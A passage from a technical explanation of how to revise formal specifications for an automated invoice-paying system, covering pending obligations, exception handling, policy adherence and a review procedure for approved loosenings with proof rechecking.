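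This evidence is preliminary. The paper is a single-author preprint, and all its data are synthetic, including the hospital alarms. The test also covers only events observed before the revision takes effect, so expecting the revision to keep working means assuming that conditions stay similar.

### Obligations that are pending when the rules change

A revision can take effect while the system still has duties under the old version. Suppose V3 requires the system to record the decision after every question. The system asks a human on Friday, and V4 replaces V3 on Monday, before the system has recorded the decision. V4 bans new questions, so it isn't obvious whether the system still has to record Friday's decision.

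Under Lanotte's rule, an obligation keeps the version under which it arose, so the system must record the decision. Without this rule, the same events could count as a success or a failure depending on when a revision took effect. In the hospital simulation, the window that applied when the alarm sounded ran from one to eight time steps, so an intervention six steps after the alarm was on time. It would have been late if somebody had retroactively applied a window of one to three steps.

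The rule is particularly useful when a revision loosens a requirement, because it means the company still owes any duty that arose before the change. To apply the rule, an auditor has to know which version was in force when each duty arose, so the record should include this.

A new ban can still conflict with an old duty. Suppose V2 requires the system to pay any invoice of 100 that a clerk has approved, and V3 bans all payments while one of these invoices is still unpaid. The duty still exists, but the system is no longer allowed to carry it out. The company could avoid the conflict by writing V3 as "Pay nothing, except invoices of 100 that a clerk approved before this version took effect". This still tightens V2, because V2 already permitted those payments.

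### Loosening only in exceptional cases

Many loosenings add an exception to a rule that otherwise stays the same. In *Evolving Specification Engineering*, Pavlovic, Pepper and Smith give the example of a car whose radio, CD player, phone and navigation system share one data connection. Designers may first assume that the CD player always gets the four channels it needs, and decide later what happens when fewer are free.

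Adding the exception can violate refinement in two ways. Recognising an exception interrupts normal operation, which can break a guarantee that something will eventually happen. Handling it introduces behaviour the original specification didn't permit, which can break a prohibition.

Pavlovic and colleagues show how to keep the old guarantees for normal operation. Let E mean that an exception has occurred, B be a guarantee of the original system, and H be the requirement for handling exceptions. The new system satisfies

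(¬E ∧ B) W (E ∧ H)

where "X W Y" means that X holds until Y does, or for ever if Y never does. The old guarantee therefore holds until the first exception, and H applies when one occurs.

Suppose the company wants to replace V1 with a version that lets the system pay an invoice of 900 if a court orders it to. Here E means that a court order has arrived, and H could be "pay the invoice named in the order and ask a human about all others". Until the first court order arrives, the system still pays at most 4,000 over any ten rounds.

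This is safer than adding the assumption "no court order ever arrives" to V1. If that assumption failed, the system could do anything, but H still limits what it does. The old guarantee also holds at every point before the exception, so a court order next year couldn't excuse a payment made today.

The method preserves the old system's guarantees only if no exception occurs at a point where the old system was required to take a particular step. It also doesn't include a way to return to normal operation after an exception. The company would have to add one and show that the old guarantees apply again once normal operation resumes.

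*Retrenchment*, a method developed by Richard Banach and Michael Poppleton, applies a similar approach to individual operations. Each new operation must either match the old one, as in refinement, or satisfy a written *concession* that describes how the result may differ. Reviewers can see from the concession what the new version gives up, but guarantees about the old version don't automatically hold where a concession applies.

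### What a revision means for existing systems

A revision can affect the systems that follow a specification as well as the proofs about that specification. *Preservation of Policy Adherence under Refinement*, by Solhaug and Stølen, studies systems whose policies change during development. In their terms, a system *adheres* to a policy if it does what the policy requires, does nothing the policy prohibits, and offers every choice it must offer under the policy.

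A system that adheres to a stricter policy provably also adheres to any policy that the stricter one refines. So if the company replaces V4 with V3, a system that refuses every invoice still complies and needs no changes.

A system that complied with a policy may violate a tightened version of it. Solhaug and Stølen find the traces the system can produce that only the new policy forbids, then add them to the traces that the system's specification forbids. They prove that the resulting specification adheres to the new policy.

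This repair can remove too much. If the new policy forbids everything the system can do, the repaired specification permits no traces and adheres to the policy only vacuously. A developer therefore still has to check that some system can satisfy the repaired specification.

The paper also proves that a system adheres to a set of rules exactly when it adheres to each rule separately, so developers who change one rule need to recheck only that rule. This holds for the paper's policies, in which every rule applies independently, but not for rulebooks with priorities or exceptions that depend on other rules.

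A reviewer can therefore divide the differences between an old version V and a new version V′ into two sets:

- V \ V′ contains the newly forbidden behaviours, which existing systems may have to stop producing.
- V′ \ V contains the newly permitted behaviours, which may invalidate existing proofs.

A tightening has only newly forbidden behaviours, while an incomparable revision has both kinds.

### A procedure for an approved loosening

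Suppose V4 is in force and the company wants to let the system do more than refuse invoices. Before anyone approves the change, the reviewer should record a counterexample, a behaviour that the new version permits and V4 forbids. This shows the approver concretely what the change allows.

One counterexample may not show everything important that a revision newly permits. If someone proposed replacing V4 with V0, the solver might return a run in which the system asks a human about an invoice of 100. That looks harmless, but V0 also permits paying invoices of 900. For rules that judge each round separately, the reviewer can list every newly permitted pair. For more complicated rules, they can ask the solver for a counterexample of each important kind, such as one that includes a payment.

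The record should also contain the reason for the loosening, the approver's name and the exact text they approved. Wu and colleagues point out that an AI agent's action may change after someone approves it, so that the approval covers only an earlier version. A draft revision can change in the same way, so any later change that permits more should need a new approval.

Next, the reviewer has to find the proofs that relied on the removed restriction. Suppose somebody has proved that V ⊆ P. Every behaviour in V′ is either in V, and so in P, or newly permitted. Therefore

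V′ ⊆ P exactly when V′ \ V ⊆ P

The reviewer only has to check the newly permitted behaviours. If they all satisfy P, the guarantee still holds, even if its original proof relied on the removed restriction.

The reviewer can save more work by checking V′ against earlier versions of the specification. If V′ refines one of them, everything proved for that version still holds. The reviewer can therefore find the latest earlier version that V′ refines and recheck only the guarantees proved for later versions.

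The table applies this to four possible loosenings of V4. The company proved the limit of 4,000 over ten rounds for V1, "never pays" for V3 and "never asks" for V4.

| Added to V4 | Latest earlier version it refines | Pays at most 4,000 over ten rounds | Never pays | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asking about any invoice | V3 | holds | holds | fails |
| paying 100 | V2 | holds | fails | holds |
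| paying 400 | V1 | holds | fails | holds |
| paying 900 | V0 | fails | fails | holds |

If the company permits payment of invoices of 100, for example, the new version refines V2, which refines V1, so the limit of 4,000 needs no new check. The other two guarantees need to be checked again. The newly permitted behaviours include payments but no questions, so "never pays" fails and "never asks" still holds.

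This method doesn't work for hyperproperties, because a new behaviour can violate one when combined with an old behaviour. If the rule is that the system must give the same answers whenever the same invoices arrive, the reviewer has to compare each newly permitted run with the old runs as well as with the other new ones.

Other parts of the system may also rely on the removed restriction. If another part's contract assumes that the system never asks a human, permitting questions makes that assumption unsafe. The reviewer has to check the contracts of connected parts and the proofs about the whole system. If the whole system has specification S₁ ∩ S₂ and S₁′ replaces S₁, a guarantee P still holds exactly when (S₁′ \ S₁) ∩ S₂ ⊆ P. The other part, specified by S₂, may rule out the new behaviours that would break P.

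If a guarantee fails, the company has to decide whether it still needs that guarantee. It can drop the guarantee, prove a weaker one, or restore the protection another way. For example, if the company lets the system pay invoices of 900, it could prove a weaker limit of 9,000 over ten rounds, or keep the limit of 4,000 by requiring the system to refuse any payment that would take the total above it. Anyone who relied on a dropped guarantee should hear about the change before it takes effect.

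The approved version then starts a new chain, and reviewers compare the next revision with it instead of V4. The company should store the approved version with a list of the guarantees that survived and those the company proved again, because the old chain no longer shows which guarantees hold.

A revision that only adds permissions can't make a realizable specification unrealizable, and every stored witness trace is still permitted. Some requirements may also stop being vacuous. For example, the requirement to record human decisions may no longer be vacuous if the revision allows the system to ask humans again.

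If a loosening is needed only temporarily, the company can give it an end date, as in "The system may pay invoices of 100 until 1 May". The old ban returns when the permission ends, without another revision. Under the tightening-only rule, later versions in the new chain may make the end date earlier, but extending it needs a new approval.
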